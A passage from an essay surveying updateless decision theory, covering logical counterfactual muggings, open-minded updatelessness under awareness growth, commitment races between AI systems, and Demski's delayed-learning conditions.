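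That rule is better than the one based on the predictor's knowledge. The two can disagree because a predictor may know the auxiliary bit and still vary it in its hypothetical.

### Paperclips and staples

Dai's problem uses a logical coin. A paperclip maker, which wants only paperclips, wakes up and meets a predictor that has computed the millionth digit of pi. The digit is odd, which the paperclip maker confirms. The predictor has therefore made a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples, and has given the paperclip maker control of it. If the digit had been even, the universe could have produced either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples, and a staple maker, which wants only staples, would have had control. The staple maker now asks the paperclip maker to hand over the universe, arguing that both would have agreed to swap before they knew the digit.

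If the digit is unknown, a deal to swap is worth an expected ½ × 10²⁰ = 5 × 10¹⁹ paperclips, while keeping control is worth ½ × 10¹⁰ = 5 × 10⁹, ten billion times less. Once the paperclip maker takes the digit into account, swapping is worth nothing and keeping control is worth 10¹⁰.

Nesov first answered that it should keep the universe. After a coin toss, a possible counterpart saw the coin fall the other way, but no correct calculation makes this digit even, so Nesov counted the fact that it is odd as knowledge that both players share. That knowledge goes into *g*, which rules out the even case and leaves the staple maker with nothing to trade.

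Dai replied by considering an earlier point in the story, when the paperclip maker cannot yet compute the digit. If the predictor explains the setup then and offers to replace the paperclip maker with an agent that will later hand over the universe, the paperclip maker should accept by its own standards. An agent that follows Nesov's rule would therefore choose to be replaced by one that does not.

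Nesov conceded that he was confused, then went back to his first answer. He reasoned that only the loser of this lottery could ever receive the 10²⁰, and a winner who knows it has won has no reason to give that prize away, so it isn't odd that the prize becomes unobtainable. He withdrew that too in an edit, because it still seemed wrong to him that learning the digit should make the prospects worse whatever the digit is. Players who don't know the digit are in a prisoner's dilemma with a huge prize if both cooperate, while players who know it can get at most 10¹⁰.

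Nesov also tried counting four agents: the two who exist, and the two who would have existed had the digit been even. Those four don't share the digit, so they would set it aside and agree to swap. But two of the four are impossible, and he ended by saying that he no longer knew the correct decision or how to think about it. His rule gives opposite answers depending on whether impossible agents count as counterparts, and it gives no way to decide whether they do. The predictor's-information rule is no clearer here, because the story leaves out whether the predictor planned both universes before or after it computed the digit.

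*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) develops Dai's reply into an argument about programming. An AI that can't yet compute the digit writes a successor that can, and will collect whatever the successor wins in a logical version of counterfactual mugging. The AI only has to decide whether the successor pays if asked. Writing a successor that pays amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. The AI thinks the two are equally likely, so it should write a successor that pays, even though the successor may find the digit as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4.

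In Dai's thread, Nesov objected that the successor could compute the digit and make its payment depend on the result. Another commenter pointed out that the mugger asks for money only if the digit has a particular parity, so the request already reveals the parity, and computing the digit would add nothing for the payment to depend on. Someone replying under the later post accepts that this case is new but tentatively concludes against paying. In the standard updateless picture, observations only locate the agent within a fixed set of possible worlds, whereas learning a digit changes which worlds she considers possible.

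The programming argument is sound for an AI that once didn't know the digit, but Dai's paperclip maker can compute it from the moment it starts running. Like Carol, who never rewrote herself, the paperclip maker made no earlier commitment, and the argument gives it no reason to act as though it had.

If the staple maker is right, Dai argues, it is unclear how much ignorance an agent should pretend to have, since one could equally ask what deal it would have made before it knew the first digit of pi, or that 1 + 1 = 2. If the staple maker is wrong, perhaps the two shouldn't swap even while the digit is unknown. Dai gives a practical version in which two people are building an AI together and must combine their goals. They can fix the weight of each goal now, but the weights will probably look mistaken once they know how efficiently the AI can serve each goal. Or they can give the AI both sets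 of goals and have it apply a bargaining formula later, when it knows more. By the staple maker's reasoning, they would bargain as if they knew even less than they do now.

A commenter under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* recommends handing over the universe for a different reason. If such games take place in vast numbers of universes, the roles are reversed in about half of them, so paperclip makers gain from a general practice of giving way. Their partners are then real staple makers elsewhere. The commenter admits this depends on what the agents want. For example, an agent that values pieces of paper stating that the millionth digit of pi is odd may not be able to trade places in this way. In Dai's thread, an objector to a similar idea argued that keeping the universe is the best response to each single case, and that giving way is best only for the different problem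 of dividing up all such universes at once.

### An offer about the second prime

A case in the discussion under *Two Types of Updatelessness* involves a much more obvious mathematical fact. A predictor tells the agent that it would have given her $100 if the second prime were 4, but only if she would have given it $1 otherwise. It then asks for the dollar. The second prime is 3, and to be unsure of that the agent would have to imagine herself in an artificial state of ignorance. The commenter who devised the case thought the agent should instead model how the predictor came to choose this question, using her real uncertainty about the predictor's origins. To do so, she would have to remove from the model her knowledge that those origins led to this question. The commenter didn't know how to do that, or how far back the agent should go.

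Demski took this as advice to adopt the predictor's state of ignorance, and objected. In his view, the main reason to be updateless is that an agent who chooses policies by her own prior has no motive to replace her decision theory, and no similar reason supports using the predictor's beliefs. An agent who used them would pay in every such mugging, including those that are bad deals. He asked whether she would really give up $10 for the sake of $1 million in a world she had always thought incredibly unlikely, just because the predictor thought it likely.

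Suppose her prior for that world was one in a billion. A policy of paying is then worth

10⁻⁹ × $1,000,000 − (1 − 10⁻⁹) × $10 ≈ $0.001 − $10 = −$9.999.

If the predictor thought the chances were even, the same policy is worth $499,995 by the predictor's beliefs. The agent would need a prior of about one in 100,000 to break even, which is ten thousand times higher than her actual prior.

This seems to merit refusal if the rule means adopting the predictor's *credences*. A more careful version would condition the agent's own prior on the predictor's *evidence*. She would then keep her $10, because being ignorant of something is not evidence for it. But that version helps little with mathematics. A predictor that knows nothing about primes has no evidence about them for her to condition on, so she must rely on her own prior about arithmetic, which the commenter had hoped to avoid.

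Demski then partly retreated. To find out what the agent would do if the second prime were 4, the predictor may have to imagine a copy of her with altered beliefs, which thinks the false world likely and the real one unlikely. If the agent could receive the $1 million, the copy's choice decides whether she gets it. If she is asked for the $10 instead, her choice decides whether the copy gets the $1 million, at least in the copy's opinion. Each can help the other at a small cost, as in the prisoner's dilemma, so an updateless agent who bargains well with agents like herself might pay.

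She would do so only if, before she knew what the predictor would do, she thought she had a reasonable chance of receiving the money. At a 1% chance, the arrangement is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 − 0.99 × $10 = $9,990.10. At one in a billion, she expects to lose nearly $10, as before, and Demski calls a predictor that offers such terms a "cheapskate" not worth dealing with. The commenter also conceded that she probably shouldn't pay for the second prime unless the predictor does some really dramatic editing.

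### How the predictor picks its questions

The commenter still held that the agent shouldn't pay a predictor that searches for complicated false statements and makes offers about those, even if each statement looks to her like a coin toss. At the usual stakes, the agent pays $100 if the statement is false and receives $1,000 if it is true. A policy of paying is worth $450 on average if the predictor picks statements at random from a set in which half are true, but it loses $100 every time if the predictor searches for false ones.

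Years earlier, a reader of *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* had raised the same worry that a predictor who knew the 10,000th digit of pi beforehand could reliably take the agent's money. Nesov answered that the predictor isn't trying to win and that its decision to play doesn't depend on the digit. He also suggested treating the position of the digit as the random element. The 10,000th decimal digit is 8 and the 10,001st is 5, so choosing between those positions at random is equivalent to tossing a coin.

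The predictor's knowledge matters less than whether that knowledge affected its choice of question. A predictor that has memorised a million digits can still choose at random which one to ask about. Tossing a physical coin separates the outcome from the predictor's motives, but as a commenter under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* points out, nothing comparable does this for a digit, so the agent has to consider why the predictor picked that one.

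She will often be unsure whether the predictor searches for falsehoods or picks blindly. Suppose that before any offer, she gives these possibilities credences of 75% and 25%. A policy of paying is then worth 0.25 × $450 − 0.75 × $100 = $37.50. Then the predictor asks for money. A searching predictor always asks and a blind one asks only half the time, so the request raises her credence that it searches to 6/7. If she uses this new credence in the same calculation, paying is worth about −$21. She therefore needs to know whether the request counts as evidence about the predictor or belongs with the information she sets aside. The commenter ran into this difficulty when trying to remove the agent's knowledge of the question from her model.

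The answer also depends on how many offers her policy covers. If she already knows that she is in one particular mugging and that it is based on a contradiction, such as "P and not P", the predictor is a cheapskate. But she might also know that the predictor chose the sentence by a process that was equally likely to select a true one. The last reply in the exchange suggests that she could then pay as part of a policy that does well over many muggings, even though she was never uncertain about this one.

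### Several predictors, or none

Suppose two predictors will each give an agent $500 after tails if they foresaw that she would pay $100 after heads, and a single payment would satisfy both. The first set its terms when everyone thought the coin was fair, and the second set its terms after a report, which the agent has also read, that the coin has a 95% chance of landing heads. Paying is worth ½ × $1,000 − ½ × $100 = $450 given the first predictor's information, but 0.05 × $1,000 − 0.95 × $100 = −$45 given the second's. The predictor's-information rule doesn't specify whose information the agent should use, so it doesn't determine whether she should pay.

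She could use only what both predictors knew, which would lead her to pay. But suppose both had read the report, so that she would refuse. A third predictor that hadn't read it could make her pay by promising one cent on the same terms. It seems wrong that so small a prize should make her disregard what she knows about the coin.

The shared-knowledge rule has a similar problem with the anti-mugger, who rewards people for refusing the mugger. Suppose the agent was equally likely to meet either, and has met the mugger. If her only counterpart is the self who would have seen the mugger's coin fall tails, both know they met the mugger, so she pays. If the self who meets the anti-mugger also counts, the agent must set aside which predictor she met as well, and she refuses, as a fully updateless agent would. It seems she has to coordinate with anyone whose payoff depends on her act, which favours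 refusing. If so, the one-bit version of the rule is only a shortcut for problems where nobody else's payoff depends on what she does.

The predictor's-information rule doesn't apply to the absent-minded driver, because his problem has no predictor. The shared-knowledge rule works well there. His counterpart at the other intersection knows exactly what he knows, so he sets nothing aside, and if they judge a joint policy by how the whole trip turns out, they continue with probability 2/3. In the version of Sleeping Beauty with coloured rooms, Beauty sets aside the colour and pays up to 2/3 for a ticket in either room. She avoids the hybrid rule's awkward plan to buy at almost any price in the room she isn't in. If nobody else's acts or payoffs are connected with hers, as when she bets alone on balls from an urn, she has no counterparts and updates on everything.

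### Predictors that edit the agent's beliefs

Nesov's original post describes how a predictor might consider a false mathematical fact. Suppose the agent is a program that computes the 10,001st digit of pi and hands over $100 only if the digit is odd. The digit is odd, so running the program unaltered can't show what it would do if the digit were even. The predictor therefore replaces the result of that one calculation with "even" and runs the rest. The altered program doesn't pay, so the predictor gives the real one no reward.

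This is straightforward if the program computes the digit in one identifiable place. *Doubts about Updatelessness* considers agents that calculate it in many ways at once. Suppose two agents both know the digit is odd, and both would refuse to pay if they believed it was even. The predictor overwrites only the calculations it recognises. One agent then believes the digit is even and refuses. The other calculates the digit in a way the predictor doesn't recognise, so it still gets the right answer. It realises that it would be asked for money only inside the predictor's simulation, so it pays, and its real counterpart collects the reward.

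The post calls the problem unfair because the predictor rewards how an agent thinks rather than what it does. It compares the problem to one where a predictor simulates a version of someone who believes that the moon is about to hit the Earth. She probably can't control what that version of her would do, and no sensible policy could be expected to cover it. Two-boxers also call Newcomb's problem unfair, but their complaint is weaker because that predictor responds only to which boxes the agent would take.

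In the comments on Nesov's post, Dai concluded more broadly that no decision theory is reflectively stable if stability has to hold against every such predictor. An agent who knew the predictor's code and stood to gain enough would rewrite her own code in whatever way earned the reward.

Demski proposes excluding unfair predictors. He suggests that a predictor is fair if it shows a copy of the agent evidence that she currently expects she might see, and unfair if it gives the copy a completely different prior. The ordinary mugging passes this test, but the offer about the second prime fails. An offer about a distant digit of pi passes as long as the agent hasn't computed the digit, because she might still be told that it is even. Once she has computed it, the same offer fails. One therefore has to choose when to ask what the agent expects before applying the test.

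## Revising the prior when new possibilities come to mind

Demski's test for a fair predictor depends on what evidence the agent expects she might see. Sometimes she sees something she had never thought of, like a player who discovers halfway through a board game that it has a rule she didn't know about. Philosophers call it *awareness growth* when an agent conceives of a possibility for the first time. The theories described so far give little guidance about it, because they assume a prior that already covers every possibility that matters.

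Conditionalization can't add a new possibility to the prior, because it only moves credence among possibilities the agent has already considered. If someone is certain that either Smith or Jones will win an election, conditionalization leaves her certain of this even after it occurs to her that Brown might run too.

Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), distinguish two ways for an updateless agent to respond to growth in her awareness. Both refer to *time 0*, the standpoint from which she decided to be updateless. A *closed-minded* agent ignores the growth in her awareness and keeps to her plan. This makes her consistent over time but may leave her without instructions. If she learns of a rule that makes her planned act impossible, she has to improvise, perhaps by following the nearest policy she can still carry out.

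An *open-minded* agent replaces her old prior with the one she currently thinks she should have had at time 0, defined over all the possibilities she is now aware of. She then follows the policy that is best by the new prior among those consistent with what she has already done. Ordinary evidence still guides her acts but doesn't change how she ranks policies. In the general scheme, P changes and *g* stays the same.

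Suppose the mugger's coin has landed heads, and an open-minded agent only now realizes that the coin might have two heads. She decides that she should have given this a credence of 20% at time 0. Her new prior for tails is 0.8 × ½ = 40%, so a policy of paying is worth 0.4 × $1,000 − 0.6 × $100 = $340, and she pays. She does not update on the coin landing heads, which would have raised her credence in a two-headed coin to a third and lowered her credence in tails to 0. She would refuse only if she thought her credence in a two-headed coin at time 0 should have been above 9/11, or about 82%.

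### Chicken against a perfect predictor

The main example in Macé and colleagues' paper is a version of Chicken, in which Alice and an opponent drive straight at each other and each can swerve or dare. Alice gets −10 if they crash, −1 if only she swerves, and 0 if only the opponent swerves. The opponent predicts her policy perfectly and chooses its own best response. Alice sees the opponent's move before she makes her own.

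If Alice is updateful, she swerves when she sees the predictor dare, since losing 1 is better than losing 10. The predictor foresees this and dares, so she ends up with −1. If her policy is to dare no matter what she sees, the predictor swerves and she gets 0. An updateless Alice therefore always dares. As with the transparent boxes, what she would do in a situation helps determine whether she faces it.

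Always daring is riskier for Alice if some predictors dare no matter what she would do. Macé and colleagues call these predictors *crazy*, although they needn't be irrational. One might have committed to a hard bargaining position because of an idea of fairness that she has never considered. Another might have mispredicted her.

Let *p* be Alice's prior that the predictor is crazy. Always daring gets her 0 against a normal predictor and −10 against a crazy one, so its expected value is −10*p*. If her policy is instead to swerve when the predictor dares, both types will dare and she gets −1. She should therefore adopt the swerving policy if *p* exceeds 1/10.

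At a prior of 5%, always daring is worth −0.5, so she keeps to that policy. If the predictor dares too, she can tell that it is crazy, because a normal one would have swerved. She still dares, knowing that they will crash, much as an updateless agent in Bomb takes a box even though she can see that it will kill her.

### Exploiting an open mind

Now suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She plans to dare and is sure the predictor will swerve. It dares instead, and she thinks of the crazy type only after that.

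A closed-minded Alice drives on as if she had never had the thought. An open-minded Alice works out what *p* should have been. If she follows the principle of indifference, which gives equal credence to each possibility, she settles on 1/2 and swerves.

| | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Average if *p* = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| Open-minded | −1 | −1 | −1 |

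A normal predictor can exploit this. It predicts her whole policy, including what she will do after her awareness grows, so it knows that if it dares, she will think of crazy predictors and swerve. It therefore dares, and she gets −1, whereas a closed-minded agent would have got 0.

The trick works only if her new prior for the crazy type is high enough. If she decides that it should have been 5%, she keeps daring, and a normal predictor gains nothing by surprising her. An updateful agent with the same prior would swerve, so an open-minded agent is harder to pressure into swerving than an updateful one.

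Macé and colleagues call an agent *exploitable* in this way if, for some priors and some adversary, the adversary's best policy increases the agent's awareness, and the policies she then ranks highest have lower expected utility than the ones she ranked highest before. Both expected utilities are calculated with her new prior, given that she faces this adversary. In the example, they are −1 for the new policies and 0 for the old ones.

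They then define two kinds of open-minded agent. The *ex ante optimal* kind always follows the best available policy according to the revised prior. The *unexploitable* kind does the same unless revising her policy would make her exploitable, in which case she keeps to a policy that was acceptable before her awareness grew. If *p* is above 1/10, the first kind must swerve when the predictor surprises her, and the second must dare, so no agent can be both kinds in every problem.

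Macé and colleagues prefer the ex ante optimal version. Alice endorses her new prior, and by that prior yielding does better on average, even counting cases where a normal predictor exploits this. Also, if she meets a crazy predictor, its daring will make her aware of the crazy type, and under the unexploitable rule she will then crash into it while believing that a different policy would have been better. They conclude that this rule gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation.

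A defender can add that awareness growth creates no new weakness. If Alice had known about crazy predictors from the start and had given them the same prior, she would also have yielded, and normal predictors would have profited just as much.

That is true of this example, but an opponent may be able to choose which possibilities Alice thinks of. Suppose there is also an extortionist, which swerves if Alice would always dare, but otherwise dares and then makes further demands that bring her total loss to 20. If she had thought of all three types, her prior would have been 75% normal, 15% crazy and 10% extortionist. Always daring would then be worth 0.15 × (−10) = −1.5, and yielding 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−20) = −2.9, so she should always dare. But if a normal predictor brings only the crazy type to her mind, and she gives it 15%, yielding seems better (−1 rather than −1.5). She then gives up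 always daring, which she was already doing and which is the best policy given all three types.

### Commitment races

The main worry behind the proposal is that AI systems will commit themselves before they have thought enough. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Daniel Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how this could happen among agents who choose only by expected consequences. Such agents give in to credible threats, and they make threats whenever they expect the victim to give in. In Chicken, the first driver to throw out her steering wheel wins. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit as soon as possible, even though each would choose better commitments after more thought. Being first depends mainly on which commitments each agent has already learned about when it makes its own, rather than on clock time.

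Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so it is attractive in such a race, but it can end badly. *The Commitment Races problem* gives the example of two AIs that each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them but disagree about what counts as bullying. One objects to any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution, and the other to any demand for more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into war.

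Two reasonable standards can conflict. Suppose, for example, the AIs have 100 units of energy to divide, and the first can use at most 50. The Nash solution is the split that maximizes the product of their gains, which gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could have received, so the first gets 33⅓ and the second 66⅔. If the first insists on its Nash share and the second on its Kalai–Smorodinsky share, they demand 116⅔ units in total.

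Kokotajlo thinks AIs may be more prone to such disasters than people are, partly because an AI can make a lasting and credible commitment by changing its code. He resolved to be updateless when he first learned of the idea, and is now glad he had no way to bind himself to it.

Open-mindedness is meant to let an agent commit early without being bound by her failure to think of some possibilities. Suppose one of the AIs had never conceived of the other's standard of fairness. On learning of it, the AI could ask what it should have committed to if it had known that some agents hold this standard. It might then accept less than it had planned to demand.

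This doesn't end the race, because agents can still compete to influence each other's priors. Someone who makes a threat that nobody had imagined may cause an open-minded agent to add such threats to her prior, and she may then decide that the best policy was to give in. But surprising her is harder than giving her evidence, and a threat she had already considered doesn't change her prior. Open-mindedness therefore probably weakens the incentive to race, though nobody has worked out by how much.

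More recent attempts to solve the problem have had mixed results. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) first argued that a superintelligent AI could resist its rivals' influence by not simulating them until it had made its own commitment. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the proposed solution could stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating to disaster.

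Another approach is to make clashes less harmful. The Center on Long-Term Risk published a research agenda on *safe Pareto improvements* in April, according to its *Summer Update 2026*. These are changes to how agents bargain that leave everyone at least as well off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. For example, two AIs might agree to bargain as though a failed negotiation would lead to war, but to settle for something less destructive if it does fail. This could help even if both had made commitments too early, as long as those commitments allowed such an agreement.

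### How to choose the new prior

Alice's choice depends on whether *p* is above 1/10, so open-minded updatelessness needs some way to set it. Macé and colleagues don't settle on one. They suggest that she might use the principle of indifference, or think about how evolution could have shaped the drivers she meets and how often it would produce one that likes to crash.

*Reverse Bayesianism*, which the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø introduced in 2013, is a popular proposal about awareness growth in general. Under this proposal, an agent who becomes aware of new possibilities without learning anything else should keep the same ratios between her credences in the old ones. If she thought Smith was twice as likely to win as Jones, she should still think so after she remembers that Brown could win too.

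Reverse Bayesianism doesn't specify how much credence the new possibility should get. Alice began with only one type of predictor in mind, so she has no ratio to preserve, and reverse Bayesianism allows any value of *p*.

The principle also has counterexamples. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, discusses one from the philosopher Anna Mahtani. You are staying with Bob, who rents his flat, and you hear someone singing in the shower. Your credence is 1/2 that the singer is Bob and 1/2 that it is the landlord, so your credence that the singer is a tenant is also 1/2. Then it occurs to you that Bob may share the flat with another tenant. "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" had equal credences, so if their ratio stays the same, you can't give any credence to the other tenant being the singer.

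Pettigrew also has a counterexample to a version of the principle restricted to mutually exclusive possibilities (unlike "Bob" and "a tenant"). Suppose you give credence 1/3 each to your friend Jan being a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, and then learn that there are two kinds of liberal. With no information about how common any of these positions is, you might reasonably give 1/4 to each of the four. You would then think Jan twice as likely to be a liberal as a conservative, where before you thought them equally likely. Someone might object that dividing a category in two shouldn't make it more probable. Pettigrew answers that, at least in politics, which positions count as main categories is little evidence of how many people hold them.

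In *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, Mahtani (2020) concludes that no plausible restriction of reverse Bayesianism gives the right results. She thinks we also need to consider the attitudes people are disposed to have towards propositions they haven't yet thought of.

Pettigrew tries to extend six arguments for conditionalization to awareness growth. Two of them rely on comparing the expected utility of plans for changing one's credences. These two give no guidance here, because an agent can't assign credences to the specific ways her awareness might grow without already being aware of them.

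Two more arguments require her present credences to be a weighted average of the credences she might come to have. This requirement is weak, because any change satisfies it if one supposes that she would have made a balancing change in some other case. For example, suppose she is evenly split on whether Jan is on the left or the right. She could plan to lower her credence in "left" to 5/12 if she thinks of a new distinction on the left, and to raise it to 7/12 if she thinks of one on the right. The average is still 1/2, so the requirement allows this odd plan.

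The last two arguments require her to keep her old credences when she merely divides an old possibility into finer ones, a requirement Pettigrew doubts in Jan's case. They don't constrain her when she thinks of something outside all her old possibilities. Alice is in that position when she first thinks of crazy predictors, so none of the six arguments determines what *p* should be.

She might have avoided this position by reserving some credence at time 0 for "something I haven't thought of". If she had reserved 8% and later taken the credence for crazy predictors from this reserve, *p* could never exceed 8%, and no surprise of this kind could make her swerve, though one could if she had reserved 20%. Many philosophers distrust such catch-all hypotheses. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, replies that orthodox Bayesianism can accommodate awareness growth, on what she calls the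 *refinement view*. Giving some probability to every coherent hypothesis would also avoid the problem, but Greco (2025), in *Humility and Complexity*, objects that only a logically omniscient agent could do this.

### Can one separate awareness from evidence?

An open-minded agent has to reconstruct a prior using every possibility she can now conceive of but none of the evidence she is supposed to set aside. The new possibilities may be hard to separate from the evidence. When the predictor dares, Alice gains both the idea of a crazy predictor and some evidence that she is facing one. She has to estimate how likely she should have thought this type was before she saw anything, but she is making the estimate because a driver is heading straight for her. If the right estimate is 5% but seeing the car raises hers to 15%, she swerves, and the predictor gets what it wanted by giving her evidence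 she was meant to exclude.

The difficulty is greater in mathematics. Suppose she first thinks of a theorem while reading its proof. To decide whether to pay in a counterfactual mugging that depends on the theorem, she needs the credence she should have given it if she had understood the statement but not seen the proof. No method for setting such credences is generally accepted. Every updateless theory that uses logical coins has this problem, but an open-minded agent faces it again each time she thinks of something new.

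Pettigrew's own view raises a further doubt about the distinction. He assumes that more than one prior can be rational, and holds that a prior has authority for someone only as long as she sees the world through it. Awareness growth often ends that authority, typically because she realises that she would have started with different credences if she had thought of the new possibility. She may then choose a new prior and condition it on all her evidence. Usually only some of her opinions are affected. For example, learning about a new political category may unsettle her opinions about Jan but not about how many white rhinos are left.

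This resembles how an open-minded agent revises her prior, and Meacham's idea of ranking strategies by one's current estimate of one's initial credences. But Pettigrew thinks that new evidence can also end a prior's authority, though more rarely, and so can illness or grief. If authority is what matters, an updateless agent should sometimes replace her prior because of what she has learned, and awareness growth is only the most common reason to replace it. Macé and colleagues could reply that replacing a prior because of evidence would give up the benefits of being updateless. That explains why an agent might want to replace her prior when her awareness grows but not when she gets new evidence, but it doesn't show that she should still trust her old prior.

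### When an open-minded agent would close her mind

Macé and colleagues think that an open-minded agent would choose to become closed-minded only if staying open-minded took more computation, if she expected it to lead her to beliefs or preferences that she doesn't now endorse, or if others would treat her differently for being closed-minded. For example, a closed-minded policy might be easier for others to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment.

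Alice may meet the last condition before the game begins. As far as she knows then, every predictor is normal, and always daring is certain to get her 0. If she suspects that some unforeseen thought could make her swerve, and that the predictor could provoke it, she has a reason to bind herself to dare. She also has a reason not to, since the thought might be a good one. To weigh these reasons, she would need an opinion about what she will believe after she becomes aware of new possibilities. Macé and colleagues note that their framework doesn't yet represent such opinions, so it is unclear whether open-minded updatelessness is reflectively stable.

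It is also unclear how far open-mindedness should extend. Suppose Alice sets *p* at 1/2 by the principle of indifference, then discovers what she considers a better principle, which gives 5%. It would be strange for her to keep a prior she now thinks she chose badly, even though no new type of predictor has occurred to her. Macé and colleagues want to extend their account to cover such discoveries, and ask whether agents should also be open-minded about their values. The forum topic page *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which Demski last edited in May 2026, uses the name more broadly still, for theories that allow some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence.

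## Updating on each fact after a delay

Demski has his own, broader kind of open-mindedness. His post *in defense of open minded udt* (2024) considers agents who also update their prior on ordinary evidence, but only after a delay. The date from which such an agent judges her policies moves forward over time but stays behind the present, whereas under the dated theories it is fixed.

### One coin, every week

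Demski begins with a counterfactual mugging that never ends. A predictor tosses one fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100 every week. If it lands tails, the predictor pays her $10,000 each week if it predicts that she would have paid that week after heads. (Demski's version swaps heads and tails.) Suppose the coin lands heads and she pays. A week later, the predictor asks her for another $100 because of the same toss.

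These are the stakes of Nesov's original mugging, so each week in which she is willing to pay has an expected value of $4,950 before the toss. Because this value is the same every week, a fully updateless agent who pays once will pay every week. An agent who updates on the toss after *n* weeks pays *n* times and then stops. Suppose the offers last ten years, or 520 weeks.

| She updates on the toss | Value before the toss | Result after heads | Result after tails |
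|---|---|---|---|
| at once | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| after 10 weeks | $49,500 | −$1,000 | $100,000 |
| never | $2,574,000 | −$52,000 | $5,200,000 |

If the offers go on forever, the totals in the last row are finite only if the agent discounts the future. At a discount of 0.1% a week, always paying has an expected value of $4.95 million before the toss and costs $100,000 after heads.

By these figures, she should never stop. Demski suspects that by the hundredth week she will still feel foolish for giving up so much for a world that never existed. Some readers did not share this intuition, and pointed out that a single mugging with higher stakes would serve just as well as the repeated one. Demski conceded that the example mostly persuades people who already have the intuition.

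If the predictor instead tosses a *new* coin each week, an agent who always pays wins about half the time and is almost certain to finish the ten years far ahead. Demski wants a theory under which the agent learns to pay when the coins are new and eventually stops paying when the coin is always the same.

### Lizard World

His stronger argument is about how an agent comes to face a decision problem. People discussing counterfactual mugging usually assume that the agent's prior contains little besides a fair coin and a reliable predictor. A more realistic agent starts with a broad prior and learns about predictors from experience. The usual verdict then holds only if nothing else in her prior affects what she should do when the predictor appears.

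Suppose her prior gave her a 50% chance of ending up in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake, and reward anyone whose policy is to behave that way. (They make an exception for responses to their own offer, which is itself a counterfactual mugging.) She finds herself on Earth, where a mugger asks her for $100 at the usual stakes. By her prior, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $450 = $225, and a policy of refusing is worth half of the lizards' reward. If that reward is more than $450, she refuses, even though she can see that she isn't in Lizard World.

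With a prior of one in a million for Lizard World, the reward would have to exceed about $450 million. But the priors Demski has in mind are very broad. The Solomonoff prior, for example, assigns some probability to every hypothesis a computer program can express, including ones in which the lizards offer very large rewards. An agent needs a broad prior to learn from experience, but if she is updateless, her actions can still depend on the strange worlds in that prior after experience has ruled them out.

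Wei Dai asked whether this is a special problem for updateless agents, since an updateful one might also believe that a god will reward her after death for never eating apples. Demski thinks the updateless agent is significantly worse off, because she must take the lizards into account as well as the god. Another reader suggested that lizards who punish a behaviour might cancel out those who reward it. Demski agreed that he had overstated his case, but doubted that everything would cancel. He now expects only that an agent with a carelessly chosen broad prior will often be influenced more by worlds she has ruled out than by the one she is in.

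### Two conditions on learning

Demski states two conditions that a learning agent might satisfy. Let P₀ be her prior and Pₜ be that prior conditioned on everything she has observed by time *t*.

Under *Eventual Learning*, she acts at each time *t* as a fully updateless agent would if her prior were Pₛ, where *s* = *f*(*t*) and *f* increases over time without limit. In the general scheme, *g* is everything she had observed by time *f*(*t*). If *f*(*t*) = *t*/2, for example, she updates in week 20 on what she saw in week 10, and in week 1,000 on what she saw in week 500. Every fact eventually enters the prior, so at some point she stops paying on the old coin toss and stops trying to please the lizards.

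*Learning-UDT* (UDT stands for updateless decision theory) requires that, for every *n*, there is a time after which all of an agent's decisions maximise expected utility according to Pₙ. She must therefore eventually do what her original prior, P₀, recommends and also what each of her later, better-informed priors recommends. This is impossible in the weekly mugging, where P₀ always favours paying and any prior updated on the toss favours refusing. An agent can satisfy Learning-UDT only if her original prior gives little weight to such endless connections between possible worlds.

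Eventual Learning changes the decision theory and allows any prior, while Learning-UDT keeps the theory and restricts the prior. According to Demski, an agent who is fully updateless and satisfies Eventual Learning will satisfy Learning-UDT. This seems to need a further assumption. Suppose an agent was equally likely to meet the mugger or the anti-mugger, then learned that it was the mugger, then learned that the coin fell heads, and is now asked every week to pay. Refusing is best under both her original prior and her latest beliefs, but paying is best under the beliefs she held after learning it was the mugger and before learning how the coin fell. If she always refuses, she is fully updateless and satisfies Eventual Learning, but she does not satisfy Learning-UDT.

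Neither condition rules out a delay of zero. With *f*(*t*) = *t* she is updateful and refuses every mugger, including one who uses a new coin each week. Demski wants the delay to be long enough that she hasn't yet updated on this week's coin, but short enough that she has updated on the predictor's record and on which planet she lives on. He doesn't say how long that is, and he doesn't claim that rationality requires Eventual Learning. He uses it to show that solutions to problems like counterfactual mugging implicitly assume an agent who has learned what problem she faces.

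### Policy selection

Demski had suggested a similar device in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), where the delay applies to calculation instead of observation. It uses a *logical inductor*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. An updateful agent would run the inductor for *n* steps and take the act that then looked best. Under *policy selection*, she pauses it after far fewer steps, *f*(*n*), which might be the logarithm of *n* (about 20 for a million steps, in base 2). She uses its rough beliefs at that point to choose a policy, which is a program that takes the inductor's later beliefs as input and returns an act. Then she runs the inductor to step *n* and takes the act the program returns.

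Policy selection helps in a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent has more computing power than the predictor and can work out what it predicted. If she works this out before deciding, she takes both boxes and usually finds the second one empty, as she would if the boxes were transparent. Under policy selection, she commits to taking one box before she has worked out the prediction. If the predictor has time to reproduce her brief first stage of reasoning, it foresees this choice and fills the second box. Similarly, she pays in a counterfactual mugging with a logical coin if the digit takes more than *f*(*n*) steps to compute.

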